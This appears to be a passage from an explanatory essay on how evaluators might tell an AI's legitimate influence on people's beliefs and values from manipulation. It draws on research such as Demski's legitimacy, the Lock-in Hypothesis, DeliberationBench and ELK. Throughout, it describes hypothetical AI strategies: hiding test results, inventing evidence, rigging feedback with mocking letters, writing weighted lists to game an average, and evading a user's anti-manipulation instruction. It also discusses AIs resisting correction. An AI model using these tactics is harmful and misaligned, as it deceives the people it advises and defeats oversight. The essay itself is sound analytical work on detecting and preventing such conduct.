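Now suppose the AI orders these tests and shows the shareholders only the high readings. To get ten high readings a year, it needs about 15 tests at a dirty plant and 30 at a clean one. Shareholders who assume they are seeing every result will be more than 95% sure the plant is dirty after about seven months at either plant. If the clean plant's shareholders had seen all 30 results, 10 high and 20 low, the probability they assign to the plant being dirty would have fallen to about 0.04%. An evaluator who measures only how fast shareholders become convinced can't tell the two plants apart.

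At the clean plant, the AI fails the first condition because honest testing would have led the shareholders to the opposite belief. At the dirty plant, it meets both conditions because people reach the truth faster if they don't see the readings that suggest the plant is clean. Hiding results would therefore count as manipulation at the clean plant but as teaching at the dirty one.

One way to fix the test is to judge the AI's policy over all the situations it might face. The policy must lead people to believe that emissions are high where they are high, and low where they are low. An AI that hides low readings would fail this test. An evaluator can check this by giving the AI questions whose answers the evaluator already knows, with some answers on each side. For a question nobody can answer yet, a weaker check is to have the AI argue for the opposite conclusion. If it convinces people just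 as quickly, its success in persuading them is little evidence for either conclusion.

The repaired criterion still allows an AI that knows the answer to invent reports that support it. These reports would lead the shareholders to the truth in every case, and sooner than honest tests would. The tuned emissions test, which wins votes for a clean-up by flagging some clean plants, also meets the second condition. Averaged over dirty and clean plants, the squared distance between the shareholders' belief and the truth is 0.21 without a test and 0.15 with the tuned test.

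An AI can also choose which truths people learn sooner. Suppose emissions are high, but a clean-up would eliminate 200 jobs, and shareholders who knew both facts would vote for expansion. They start out 30% confident of each fact and get one report a year about each. The AI adds nine reports a year about emissions and none about jobs. After a year, the shareholders are almost certain about the emissions but only 46% confident about the job losses, so they vote for a clean-up. Both beliefs passed the test, but the shareholders' preference moved away from expansion, where it will end up. The evaluator could apply the second condition to preferences instead, but then a teacher who explained one fact today and the other tomorrow would fail the test between the two lessons.

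*Steering the Herd* (2025) models a planner with similar powers over a whole population. The planner decides how much to spend on making each person's information clear, but doesn't falsify anything. People also learn from one another, so the clarity of one person's information affects the public belief that everyone after them encounters.

### When evidence brings opinions together

The criterion rests on the hope that evidence leads people to the same beliefs wherever they start, and that an AI supplying more of it therefore does little harm. In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when opinions merge in this way. Suppose two people watch the same endless series of events and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the second gives some positive probability to every event that the first does. Then, according to the first person's probabilities,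 their forecasts of everything still to come will converge with probability 1. If the first person's probabilities are the true ones, the second will end up forecasting as well as someone who knew them from the start.

The condition on people's starting beliefs matters. A shareholder who gives high emissions a probability of exactly 0 will stay at 0, because doubling odds of zero still gives zero. The theorem also doesn't limit how long the merging takes, so it could take longer than anyone's lifetime.

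Moreover, the theorem concerns forecasts of what people will observe, and people can agree on those forecasts while disagreeing about what the observations mean. Suppose one shareholder trusts the laboratory, while another is sure that a rival has bribed it to swap the results of dirty and clean plants. After six high readings, the first gives high emissions a probability of 96%, and the second gives them less than 1%. If two thirds of later readings are high, both will learn to expect that, and their forecasts will merge. But they'll never agree about the emissions without evidence about the laboratory, because the readings fit both accounts equally well.

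Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) discuss cases like this in *Change My View*, where people who share evidence can rationally move further apart because they weigh it by different background assumptions. They argue that persuasion in such cases requires agreement on the assumptions, and find support for this in 3,051 debates from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. An AI can therefore have its most important influence before any of the evidence arrives. If it first persuades the shareholders to distrust the laboratory, every later reading will mislead them, and each step will look to an evaluator like ordinary learning.

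### A process that settles without a fixed endpoint

Some processes always settle down, but where they settle isn't determined in advance. In a Pólya urn, you start with one red ball and one blue ball, then repeatedly draw a ball at random and return it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls converges with probability 1, but the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

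The average of the possible limits is 1/2, because a draw doesn't change the expected share. With *r* red balls and *b* blue ones, the expected share of red after the next draw is

*r*/(*r* + *b*) × (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *b* + 1) + *b*/(*r* + *b*) × *r*/(*r* + *b* + 1) = *r*/(*r* + *b*).

Adding one extra red ball at the start raises the expected limit from 1/2 to 2/3, but adding it once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour raises the expected limit only to 51/101, or about 0.505.

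An AI that speeds up the draws can't bring the urn to the limit it would have reached anyway, because that limit isn't fixed until the draws happen. The evaluator could instead compare the distribution of possible limits. Speeding up the draws would pass this test because it doesn't change the distribution, while adding the extra ball would shift it and fail. But an AI could also pass while choosing each person's endpoint, as long as the endpoints together matched the expected distribution. It could steer the large shareholders towards profit and the small ones towards the climate. A headcount of opinions would look normal, but the vote would swing to profit because votes are counted by share.

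Beliefs about emissions can recover from an unlucky start, unlike the urn, because what the plants emit doesn't depend on what people think, and new readings correct the error. Terminal preferences may be more like the urn. People often come to value what they have chosen, so one early choice can lead to many similar ones. For example, someone attached to the town they grew up in would probably have become attached to a different town if they had grown up there, and neither attachment is a mistake that further evidence would correct.

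But some changes in what people care about do seem to have an endpoint. If nearly everyone who walks through a flooded town comes to care about the people there, whatever they felt before, an AI that suggests the trip early is speeding up a change that the experience would have caused anyway. An evaluator could test this by giving people with different starting views the same experiences in different orders. If they end up in roughly the same place, accelerated convergence is a sensible test for that value. If where they end up depends on the order, an AI that chooses the order is also choosing their values. By analogy with the urn, a small push probably has the most effect on young people and on questions that people have only begun to think about, so evaluators should pay most attention to these cases.

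*Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a short post on controlling AI, proposes a test that doesn't require anyone to know the endpoint. It calls a learning process "honest" if people's final values don't depend sensitively on the AI's initial values. The penalty and bonus scores from the first section would fail this test, since one rewards the AI for lowering the shareholders' concern about emissions and the other for raising it. An evaluator could train one AI on each score and check whether the two groups of shareholders end up with different levels of concern.

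The post also says that this test would fail if an AI turned people into yes-men who agree to whatever it suggests, rather than fanatics for a particular goal. Yes-men would be useful for many different AI goals, so people would end up in the same condition whichever AI they had, and the test would not detect the manipulation.

### Profiting from delay

An AI can also do harm by delaying a belief that people will reach in the end. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) analyses this using an online platform that sells high- and low-quality products. People who keep buying a low-quality product eventually get bad news about it. But some low-quality products are "glossy", meaning that surface appeal, such as good packaging or delayed costs, temporarily hides the bad news.

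Before the platform has AI, nobody knows which products are glossy. With AI, the platform can tell from its data on similar customers. Customers know that gloss exists and correctly allow for it using Bayes' rule, but they don't realise that the platform can now tell which products have it. The platform charges whatever a customer thinks the product is worth. As long as no bad news arrives, the customer grows more confident and the price goes up.

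Write ρ for the rate at which gloss wears off and γ for the rate at which bad news then arrives. The chance that someone who keeps buying a glossy product has heard nothing bad by time *t* is

(γe^(−ρ*t*) − ρe^(−γ*t*)) / (γ − ρ).

Suppose bad news arrives, on average, a year after the gloss wears off. After three years, 6% of these customers still think well of the product if the gloss lasts an average of about five weeks, compared with 82% if it lasts an average of ten years.

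Whether the AI helps or harms customers depends on how quickly the gloss wears off. When it wears off quickly, the platform soon loses the profit from a glossy product, so it uses what it knows to steer people away from such products, and both customers and the platform do better than without the AI. When gloss lasts, the platform pushes glossy products and raises its prices as people's confidence grows. Its profits still rise, but customers end up worse off than without the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that, in this case, offering more products can harm customers further because the platform has more glossy ones to choose from.

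People who keep buying a bad product eventually learn that it is bad, as long as its initial appeal wears off. An evaluator who checked only the first condition would therefore miss the problem, but checking the second would reveal it. In the shareholders' case, the AI might recommend a carbon-offset scheme that gets excellent reviews until an audit ten years later.

The result depends on customers not suspecting the platform. If they understood what it knew, they could treat any unexpected recommendation as a warning, and the platform might then be unable to exploit its knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether people would learn this over time, and call for evidence on how common such manipulation is.

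### Agreement that feeds on itself

The ten reports a year in the earlier example were independent. If the AI had instead repeated one report ten times, and the shareholders had treated each repetition as new evidence, they would have reached 99.8% when the evidence justified only 46%. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that people and language models may make this mistake together, because models learn from what people believe, people learn from the models, and developers train the next models on the result.

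In the formal model, *N* − 1 people and one AI try to estimate a quantity. Each person takes noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, which combines everyone's current beliefs and announces the result. Each person treats the announcement as independent information, although it already contains their own earlier belief. They therefore count their own evidence twice, the AI includes the inflated belief in its next announcement, and the cycle repeats.

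Qiu and colleagues model a group of *N* − 1 people and one AI, where λ₁ is how far the AI trusts each person's stated certainty and λ₂ is how far each person trusts the AI's. They prove that everyone converges on the truth if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and has no chance of doing so if it is greater. With 100 people and trust of 0.12 each way, the product is 100 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44. Old evidence then gains 44% in weight each time it passes from people to the AI and back, so errors in the earliest measurements eventually outweigh everything people learn later. With trust of 0.09 each way, the product is 0.81, so old evidence fades and new measurements come to outweigh it.

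Having many users doesn't necessarily raise the figure above 1, because people tend to trust each voice less when there are more of them. Fact-checking and any information a model has independently of its users also lower the figure. Qiu and colleagues don't know the net effect.

They also ran simulations in which a small language model played 100 people with opinions on a public question. The people consulted an authority that seemed to be an expert but took its views from them. On all four questions tested, the group ended up near one extreme. In one run, opinions started out evenly balanced and after 200 rounds had gathered around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator watching this group would have seen fast, steady convergence, though nobody had learned anything about the question.

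The evidence from real people is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models through a third-party website. On moral, political and religious topics, the variety of concepts in users' messages fell over time for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed towards a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and aren't certain what caused the drops. A narrower range of concepts doesn't show that anyone came to believe something false.

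Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, found that people and chatbots can shift each other's stances within a single conversation, and that personalising the chatbot made both shifts larger. The people whose beliefs the AI learns from may also be unrepresentative. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study an AI that combines the beliefs of a whole population, and find that it can amplify the views of groups overrepresented in its training data even if nobody intends to favour them. People's beliefs might then converge sooner, but on the views one group already held.

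### What people would conclude after unlimited thought

People would never reach many true beliefs unaided. If the company never tests its plants and no newspaper investigates, the shareholders' probability will stay at 30% forever. Their endpoint is then 30%, and an AI that tells them the truth moves them away from it, which counts as manipulation under this criterion. So would telling people about any discovery they couldn't have made without the AI.

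A natural response is to use the reflective endpoint, which is what a person would believe or want after unlimited time to think in good conditions. Byrnes describes this version in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Under this test, an AI that pushes people towards the conclusions of an idealised copy of themselves is giving counsel, and one that pushes them away is manipulating them. The good conditions have to include access to evidence, because without it the shareholders could think forever and never discover what their plants emit.

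Byrnes considers the idea worth pursuing but has several doubts. A person who thought forever might go mad, and it isn't clear what the test should use instead. Reflection might have no definite result, or one we wouldn't welcome, and perhaps only some people would reach true beliefs. An AI guided by the endpoint might also resist correction in the meantime. If it were confident that the shareholders would eventually want a clean-up, it would have a reason to ignore their vote for expansion today. Like Harms's rule, the aim is also too abstract for any training method Byrnes knows of.

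Byrnes also asks whether this is a definition of manipulation or a different goal for AI. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed such a goal in 2004, called "coherent extrapolated volition". A powerful AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had developed further together, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. If values behave like the urn, those wishes may not agree on much. An AI that could work out what people would want would hardly need a separate rule against manipulation, because it would already know what to do for them.

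Byrnes refers readers to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether reflection has a definite result. Carlsmith doubts that idealised values can serve as an authority on what we should want. Someone who had all the relevant information would need a mind far larger than a human brain, and might want things that the original person couldn't understand. The original person would then have to decide whether this successor had discovered something precious or had gone wrong. On the view Carlsmith is examining, we can't check a method of reflection the way we can check a clock against the actual time, because there is no separate fact about a person's values to check it against.

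Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it may consider it brainwashing, while those who have read it think it opened their eyes. To say where an altruist's reflection would end, we first have to say whether it includes reading the novel. The mocking investor letters raise the same problem if every sentence in them is true. Reflection may lead shareholders to stop caring about the climate only if it includes reading the letters. We can't exclude the letters as manipulative, because we were supposed to use the endpoint to judge whether they are.

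It is hard to judge good reflection by each person's own standards, because their present standards may include the mistakes that reflection ought to remove, and their improved standards become available only after they have chosen a way to improve them. An AI could also influence those standards. An evaluator who then used them to define the endpoint would find that everything the AI had done led toward it. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that the greater danger may come after developers have solved alignment in a narrow sense, if persuasive AI still has bad effects on the way people reflect.

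These problems are worst for terminal preferences. On a factual question, such as how much a plant emits, different reasonable methods of inquiry would mostly give the same answer, so an evaluator can use the reflective endpoint without choosing between them.

### Finding out where people were heading

Even where people have an endpoint, an evaluator still has to find it. The same shareholders can't both have the AI and go without it, so the evaluator could randomly give it to some companies and not to others, then compare them. But in the earlier example, the companies without the AI would take six years to reach 95%, and the AI would have changed many times by then. No finite record can establish an endpoint, because people who have moved steadily in one direction for five years may turn back in the sixth. And if shareholders without the AI read newspapers whose reporters use it, or talk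 to people who do, their beliefs no longer show what would have happened without it.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the results of deliberative polls as a measurable substitute for the endpoint. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens gives its views on some policies, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the policies in small groups, questions competing experts, and then gives its views again. The change shows roughly where the public might move if people had time to think. The researchers took results for 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as energy, voting rules, taxes and chatbots. They then had 4,088 people each talk to one of six language models from 2025. Three quarters of the participants discussed one of these subjects, and the rest discussed travel.

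The conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after people discussed them with a model. This association was statistically significant for both the chatbot questions and the other policies, but there was no sign of it among people who talked about travel. All six models had similar effects. An evaluator would hope to see these results if the models were bringing people more quickly to views they would reach through careful discussion.

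But the match was between average shifts, which can hide how individuals changed. In the original polls, people's views moved closer together, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the conversations with the models, views were slightly more spread out than before, though not significantly more so than in the travel group, and the gap between the parties had hardly changed. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but their data don't confirm this.

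A deliberative poll is also only a stage toward an endpoint, and somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing material. Poll results go out of date, and these results came only from the United States. Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train models to match the polls, partly because a model might sometimes do better than a poll, for instance by giving people a fact that the briefing left out. They recommend investigating each large disagreement separately and being especially wary when the model's influence benefits the company that made it.

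## Asking whether the person would accept the change

An evaluator who can't tell where the shareholders' beliefs were heading could ask them whether they accept how the AI has changed them. This leaves people in charge of their own minds, and the evaluator needs no theory of what they ought to want. But the answer may depend on when the evaluator asks and exactly what the question describes.

### Before the influence or after it

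In a footnote to *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes suggests that people should ideally judge the change before it happens, because the AI's influence may have produced any approval they give afterwards.

Beforehand, though, people may not know enough to judge. Suppose the shareholders believe their plants are clean, and hear that the AI is about to make them accept a smaller profit. They will probably refuse, even if the AI would do it by reporting real evidence. Asking about the method can give a different answer:

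| What the AI does | Do they accept the result in advance? | Do they accept the method in advance? | Do they approve afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports real evidence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Invents evidence | No | No | Yes, unless they find out |
| Sends mocking letters | No | No | Yes |

The shareholders reject the result beforehand and approve of it afterwards in every row, so neither answer helps the evaluator tell learning from manipulation. Asking them about the method does help, because people can want accurate information without knowing what it will contain.

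Even so, consent to a method is more limited than it seems. In the discussion below Byrnes's post, one commenter argues that consent can turn manipulation into guidance, as in therapy or life coaching. Another replies that quite a few people who consent to therapy or coaching later feel manipulated. On this view, a client who consents is predicting, from what they know of the coach's character and ability, that they will find the changes beneficial. They aren't agreeing to everything the coach might do.

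People could also give the AI a standing instruction not to influence them in any way they would consider manipulative, and to tell them about borderline cases. A commenter who favours this imagines an AI that likes pink ponies. The AI admits to its owner that it plans to keep describing possible futures in ways that make ponies attractive, and the owner can allow or forbid this. An opponent replies that an AI that wants ponies has a reason to look for influence its owner won't recognise as manipulation, or to arrange things so that the owner never asks. Someone who knew the whole story would call this manipulation, but the owner never would. The supporter answers that an AI that really wanted to follow the instruction would use all its abilities to detect manipulation, including its own. The instruction therefore works only if training has made the AI care more about following it than about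 ponies.

### Preferences about how preferences change

Franklin and colleagues call people's views about how their preferences are changed "preference-change preferences". They distinguish these from meta-preferences, which are about what those preferences are or will become. Someone who has racist instincts and wishes they didn't has a meta-preference. A drug that removed the instincts would satisfy it, but the person might still object to a friend slipping it into their coffee.

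Franklin and colleagues describe a sludge audit, in which an organisation looks for mechanisms that work against people's interests, such as a needlessly complicated form, and removes those that conflict with people's preference-change preferences. An evaluator could apply the same idea to an AI adviser by asking shareholders in advance which methods of persuasion they accept. They might welcome measurements and site visits, tolerate the occasional joke, and reject ridicule or messages timed for when they are tired. The evaluator could then check the transcripts against this list.

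People's answers won't always be consistent. Franklin and colleagues note that people settle conflicts among their preferences differently depending on their circumstances and on how someone presents the issue. They also warn against letting a weak meta-preference automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Asking what people would want with full information and time for calm reflection doesn't avoid the problem, because favoring those conditions is itself a meta-preference. Some people, for example, feel that their true preferences show in the more emotional parts of their lives.

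An AI can change these preferences too. It could persuade the shareholders in January that ridicule is a healthy part of debate, then send the letters in February with their consent. An evaluator could use the preferences the shareholders held before January, but would then have to ignore anything they had since learned about which methods to trust.

The researcher Nora Ammann also emphasizes how a change comes about. Ammann's series of posts, *The Value Change Problem*, starts from the premise that human values are malleable and argues that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't. Ammann takes the term "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. For example, an election can be legitimate even if the worse candidate wins. Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz, one in a way that seems fine and one in a way that seems wrong.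 Both end up with the same harmless taste, so the difference must lie in the process.

Ammann's proposed criterion is how much self-determination the person has in that process. Someone who can notice the change and correct its course has more than someone who can't. This gives an AI two duties, set out in Ammann's 2023 workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. The AI must not cause illegitimate changes, and it must not prevent legitimate ones. An AI that hid the emissions evidence to keep the shareholders' instructions fixed would violate the second duty, even though it changed nobody's values.

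Self-determination doesn't settle every case. Suppose someone expects their values to change and signs a legal agreement that restricts what they can do afterwards, then resents the agreement once their values have changed. Both the signing and the change may have been entirely the person's own doing, so the criterion doesn't determine whether their earlier or later wishes should count. Ammann calls the account preliminary.

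### When you can predict how an AI will change your mind

For beliefs, philosophers have a more exact way of asking whether a person should accept a change. In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, which says that people should trust their own future opinions. Let P₀ be a person's probabilities today and P₁ their probabilities tomorrow. For any claim *A*, the principle requires

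P₀(*A* | P₁(*A*) = *x*) = *x*.

In words, if you learned today that tomorrow you will give *A* a probability of *x*, you should give it that probability now.

It follows that your present belief should equal the average of the beliefs you might hold tomorrow. To get your probability for *A*, take each value *x* that tomorrow's belief might have, multiply your probability for *A* in that case by the chance of the case, and add up the results:

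P₀(*A*) = Σₓ P₀(P₁(*A*) = *x*) × P₀(*A* | P₁(*A*) = *x*)

By the reflection principle, the last factor is just *x*, so

P₀(*A*) = Σₓ P₀(P₁(*A*) = *x*) × *x* = E₀[P₁(*A*)].

Suppose Ruth, a shareholder, assigns a probability of 0.4 to the claim that a clean-up would pay for itself within ten years. She is sure that after discussing it with the company's AI tomorrow, she will assign it 0.8. Monton (2002) quotes a version of the principle under which anyone who is certain what probability they will assign tomorrow should assign it today. If Ruth trusts the conversation, she should move to 0.8 now, since she already knows what it will show. If she stays at 0.4, she must think the AI would bring her to 0.8 whether or not the claim is true, so she should distrust the conversation.

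She could also trust the AI partly. Perhaps she thinks there is a 20% chance that it is reliable on this subject, and would put the claim at 0.8 if she knew that it was and 0.3 if she knew that it wasn't. Her belief should then be 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4. But by the same reasoning, her belief should still be 0.4 after the conversation. If she expects to be at 0.8 anyway, she expects the AI to affect her judgement of its reliability as well.

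Nothing is wrong with expecting to change your mind, as long as you can't predict the direction. If Ruth thinks she is equally likely to end up at 0.8 or at 0, her average is still 0.4, so she can reasonably talk to the AI.

One argument for the principle is that a person who breaks it can lose money whatever happens. Imagine a ticket that pays £100 if the clean-up pays for itself. Today, Ruth considers £40 a fair price and sells one. Tomorrow, when her confidence in the claim is 0.8, she considers £80 fair and buys it back. She has lost £40 whether or not the claim is true. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* says that philosophers use a similar argument to defend the usual rule for updating beliefs on evidence, so a counterexample to the reflection principle might undermine both.

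The principle has many apparent counterexamples. You are nearly certain what you had for lunch yesterday, and you expect to have no idea in a year, but that's no reason to become unsure now. If you expect to be drunk tonight and convinced that you can drive safely, that shouldn't make you more confident of it this afternoon. Critics often used cases like that of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would disturb his judgement. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to these critics and generalised the principle. Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) treats the principle as a rule for learning and other favourable changes, and adds a backward-looking rule for forgetting and other unfavourable ones.

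The principle can therefore help only if a person already knows which kind of change to expect. In both the drunk driver's case and Ruth's, a predictable shift in belief shows only that either the present opinion or the later one is flawed.

An evaluator can sometimes tell whether people are right to accept their new beliefs by using claims with known answers, some true and some false, as in the earlier check for hidden test results. Suppose 40 of 100 claims are true, and people start by giving each claim a probability of 0.4. If they give all 100 a probability of 0.8 after using the AI, it has made them overconfident. If they instead give 0.8 to 45 claims, of which 36 are true, and about 0.07 to the other 55, of which 4 are true, their confidence matches how often the claims are true, and they are right to accept their new beliefs.

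An AI can pass this check even if it chose its evidence unfairly. The tuned emissions test passes perfectly, because a flag moves the shareholders' belief to 0.5 and half of the flags are right. The shareholders should accept the new belief, though they may still wish the AI had ordered the exact test.

### Endorsement and the ideal behind it

The alignment researcher Abram Demski extends the idea from one person's future opinions to anyone's. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Demski says that one viewpoint endorses another when it expects to adopt the other's beliefs on learning what they are. If P_R is Ruth's probability and P_E is an engineer's, Ruth endorses the engineer's opinion of *A* when

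P_R(*A* | P_E(*A*) = *x*) = *x*.

A person can endorse an engineer's opinion without knowing what it is, just as a novice can't predict a chess grandmaster's next move but would gladly copy it. Endorsement can be complete or limited to certain questions, and Demski also applies it to value judgements and decisions. Its application to values matters here because no evaluator can check a new value against a list of true ones. Many people refuse to try heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more. In Demski's terms, they correctly predict their future wishes but don't endorse them.

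Demski thinks it wouldn't work to train an AI to do whatever people would endorse most. The AI would learn to predict endorsement and search for the option that gets the most, and that option would probably exploit a flaw in how people decide whom to trust. Suppose the AI can write 1,000 reports, and one of them combines a reassuring tone with impressive charts so well that shareholders trust it more than any honest report. An AI that maximises endorsement will send that one. Demski mentions a milder method, quantilising, which picks at random from the better options. If the AI picks from the top 100, it sends the deceptive report 1% of the time.

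Demski uses "legitimacy" to mean the good reasoning that people are trying to endorse. Endorsement is a person's estimate of which reasoning is good, and people know that estimate can be wrong because they have misjudged reasoning before. A change is legitimate if the process behind it deserves endorsement, even if nobody endorses it.

Demski lists dozens of features that might count towards legitimacy, and doesn't expect a short definition. For example, an argument is more trustworthy if its logic is valid, nobody built it to reach a particular conclusion, the people affected have had a chance to object, and no equally good argument supports the opposite. The letters fail several of these tests. But the list also includes the question of what counts as manipulating a human, which Demski leaves open. Legitimacy explains the purpose of the word "manipulation", but doesn't yet give an evaluator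 a way to recognise a case.

### An AI that discounts feedback it has manipulated

Demski uses legitimacy mainly to decide how an AI should treat human feedback. An AI that followed the reflection principle perfectly would endorse whatever its developers will later train it to believe. If they would predictably conclude on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it would shut down on Tuesday. The developers could in effect send advice to their earlier selves, and the AI would have no reason to resist correction.

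This AI also accepts feedback that it has corrupted. Suppose it puts the chance that expansion is the right plan at 30%, and would have the same chance of hearing "expand" if it asked the shareholders neutrally. If it sends the mocking letters first, the chance of hearing "expand" rises to 95%. An AI that trusts all future feedback would therefore treat sending the letters as a way to make expansion almost certainly right. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues described this rigging in their example of the child who chooses which parent to ask.

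Demski proposes that the AI endorse its future beliefs according to how legitimate it expects the process behind them to be. It would treat an "expand" that followed the letters as no evidence and stay at 30%. The letters would no longer make expansion look better, so the AI would have no reason to send them. Demski pictures an "envelope of legitimacy" around the futures in which feedback would still be sound, and wants people and AI to keep well inside it.

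This works only if the AI has a good sense of legitimacy. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Demski suggests that developers might instill one by training the AI to predict how people's opinions will shift over time, without supplying correct answers to the underlying questions. People revise their beliefs in a fairly trustworthy way, but more slowly than an AI, which is less trustworthy. An AI that trusted the human process would have reason to keep it going, because cutting off feedback would lose information.

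Demski accepts that an AI can also misjudge legitimacy. If the shareholders read about the emissions in a newspaper and order a clean-up, an AI that considers the newspaper manipulative might ignore the order. It would then be resisting a correction that the design should let through. Demski hopes that an AI whose sense of legitimacy started out nearly right would be able to correct the remaining errors over time, but warns that ruling out many ways of manipulating people while missing a few could easily be catastrophic.

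A commenter on *Legitimate Deliberation* doubts that there is a single ideal to approach. People's ideas of legitimacy are themselves preferences about how to interpret preferences and resolve conflicts between them, and these ideas conflict too. One shareholder may think that grief at the sight of a flooded town teaches people what matters, while another thinks only figures should count. If each applies their own standard to every later disagreement, including disagreements about the standard, they may end up with values the other finds unacceptable. An AI that started with a mixture of both standards could arrive at either set of values. Demski's hope depends on small initial differences shrinking, but in this case they would grow.

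According to the commenter, people can still use their existing notions of legitimacy to judge conflicts among those notions. They can choose a method that seems likely to reach a stable answer, knowing that a slightly different method would have reached a different one. This gives up on a unique right answer but still rules out a lot, since hardly anyone would consider invented evidence legitimate.

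### Judges the influence hasn't reached

Another way to get an uncorrupted judgement is to ask someone the influence hasn't affected, such as a person who hasn't yet read an argument. In one proposal, a model summarizes what the argument is meant to make people believe, and the person reads the summary before deciding whether to read the argument.

The proposal assumes that learning how an argument changes people affects you less than the argument would. This is often true. If a friend's politics have become extreme after months of recommended articles, you can notice the change without adopting their views. A summary is also quick to check, and writing one may not be much harder for a model than summarising a book. The people giving feedback would still spend perhaps twice as long on each argument.

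For an investor letter, the summary might read, "This is meant to make people who worry about the climate look ridiculous." Most shareholders would throw the letter away. For the honest report, it might read, "This is meant to convince you that your plants emit 50 units." Shareholders who want to know the truth would read on, but those who'd rather not know could use the summary to avoid the evidence. A conspiracy theorist could reject every correction the same way. The method works best if people judge whether the way an argument would change their minds is acceptable, and worst if they judge whether they like the conclusion.

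The summary also has to be accurate. An AI with a stake in the letter also has a stake in how the letter is summarised, so a developer would want a separate model to write the summary. Even then, the summary could miss effects that nobody intended, because training can favour text that flatters people without the model having any plan to report. A year of letters could also change what a person wants in steps that each look trivial, so someone would need to summarise the whole series as well.

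### Asking future selves who saw something else

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, relies on the judgment of people in futures that may never happen. The report is mainly about getting an AI to answer questions honestly, but an appendix, "Avoiding subtle manipulation", considers what to do about influence that people can't recognise even with honest answers.

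The appendix builds on a scheme for guiding a powerful AI. People today can't judge the distant future, but they can judge whether they would trust their selves of tomorrow. Tomorrow's self can then choose the next delegate, and so on, until someone is wise enough to judge whether the AI's action was good. At each step, the person asks the AI simple questions about what has happened to the candidates. They can find out whether tomorrow's self has eaten and is unhurt, but they may not be able to tell if someone has cleverly changed that self's values.

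Christiano and colleagues rely on subtle manipulation being rare by default, since it happens only when somebody selects an action very carefully, so they don't ask the AI to detect it. For example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible might choose a ten-second advertisement for you to watch. Five years later, you decide paperclips are wonderful and devote your life to making them. You can examine everything that happened in between without finding anything wrong. But you could have watched many other advertisements, and beforehand you had no strong preference among them. Nearly all the versions of you who watched something else think a world full of paperclips is a bad result.

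A commenter on Byrnes's post turns this into a rule, while stressing that their understanding of the proposal is uncertain. Let *V*(*A*, *a*) be how much your future self would like the results of action *A* if the AI had in fact taken action *a*. Asking for approval afterwards means looking at *V*(*A*, *A*), the opinion of the self whom the action produced. The new rule consults the selves from all the actions the AI could have taken. The simplest version takes a weighted average,

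Σₐ *p*(*a*) × *V*(*A*, *a*),

where *p*(*a*) is the weight given to each action.

Suppose there are 100 possible advertisements with equal weight. The self who saw the persuasive advertisement rates the paperclip world at +100, and each of the other 99 selves rates it at −10. If the AI counts only approval afterwards, the persuasive advertisement scores 100. If it averages the ratings of all 100 selves, the score is (100 − 990)/100 = −8.9, so the AI doesn't show the advertisement. Unlike ParetoUD, which gave every reachable version of a person a veto, averaging lets the AI act despite a few objections.

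In the commenter's other example, no single action is bad. An AI can choose among many experiences that would make you care more about cats or more about dogs. The experience in position *t* moves you by 1/2ᵗ towards one or the other, so earlier experiences have more effect. If the AI shows you only experiences that favour cats, you move by 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and if it shows you only those that favour dogs, you move by −1. The first experience decides which side of your present position you end up on.

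If experiences of both kinds are equally likely, your possible future selves are spread evenly between −1 and +1, and their average is where you are now. An AI guided by that average can therefore do little to push you either way. It also doesn't need to know which order of experiences is right, which is useful for values that, like the urn in the previous section, settle at a point that depends on early events.

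The result changes if the experiences aren't balanced. Suppose one powerful experience would move you towards cats by 1, and nothing comparable would move you towards dogs. If half the weight goes to futures in which you eventually have the experience, the average moves by 0.5. But those futures might deserve only 10% of the weight if the experience is strange and hard to produce, or 90% if it is hard to avoid, which would move the average by 0.1 or 0.9. Somebody has to choose the weights, and the choice determines how much you should come to care about cats.

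The AI can also exploit this choice. If every advertisement on a list gets equal weight and the AI writes the list, it can make 900 of the 1,000 entries versions of the persuasive one. The average is then 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = +89, and the paperclip world wins. The weights therefore have to come from a source the AI doesn't control.

### When the unusual outcome is the right one

Averaging over possible future selves gives little weight to any conclusion that few of them reach, even a good one. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people can think clearly only in air close to what they are used to, and that in any other air they go mad too gradually for anyone to notice. If the AI considers many possible atmospheres, most of the future selves it consults will be mad, and the average will favour whatever those selves believe.

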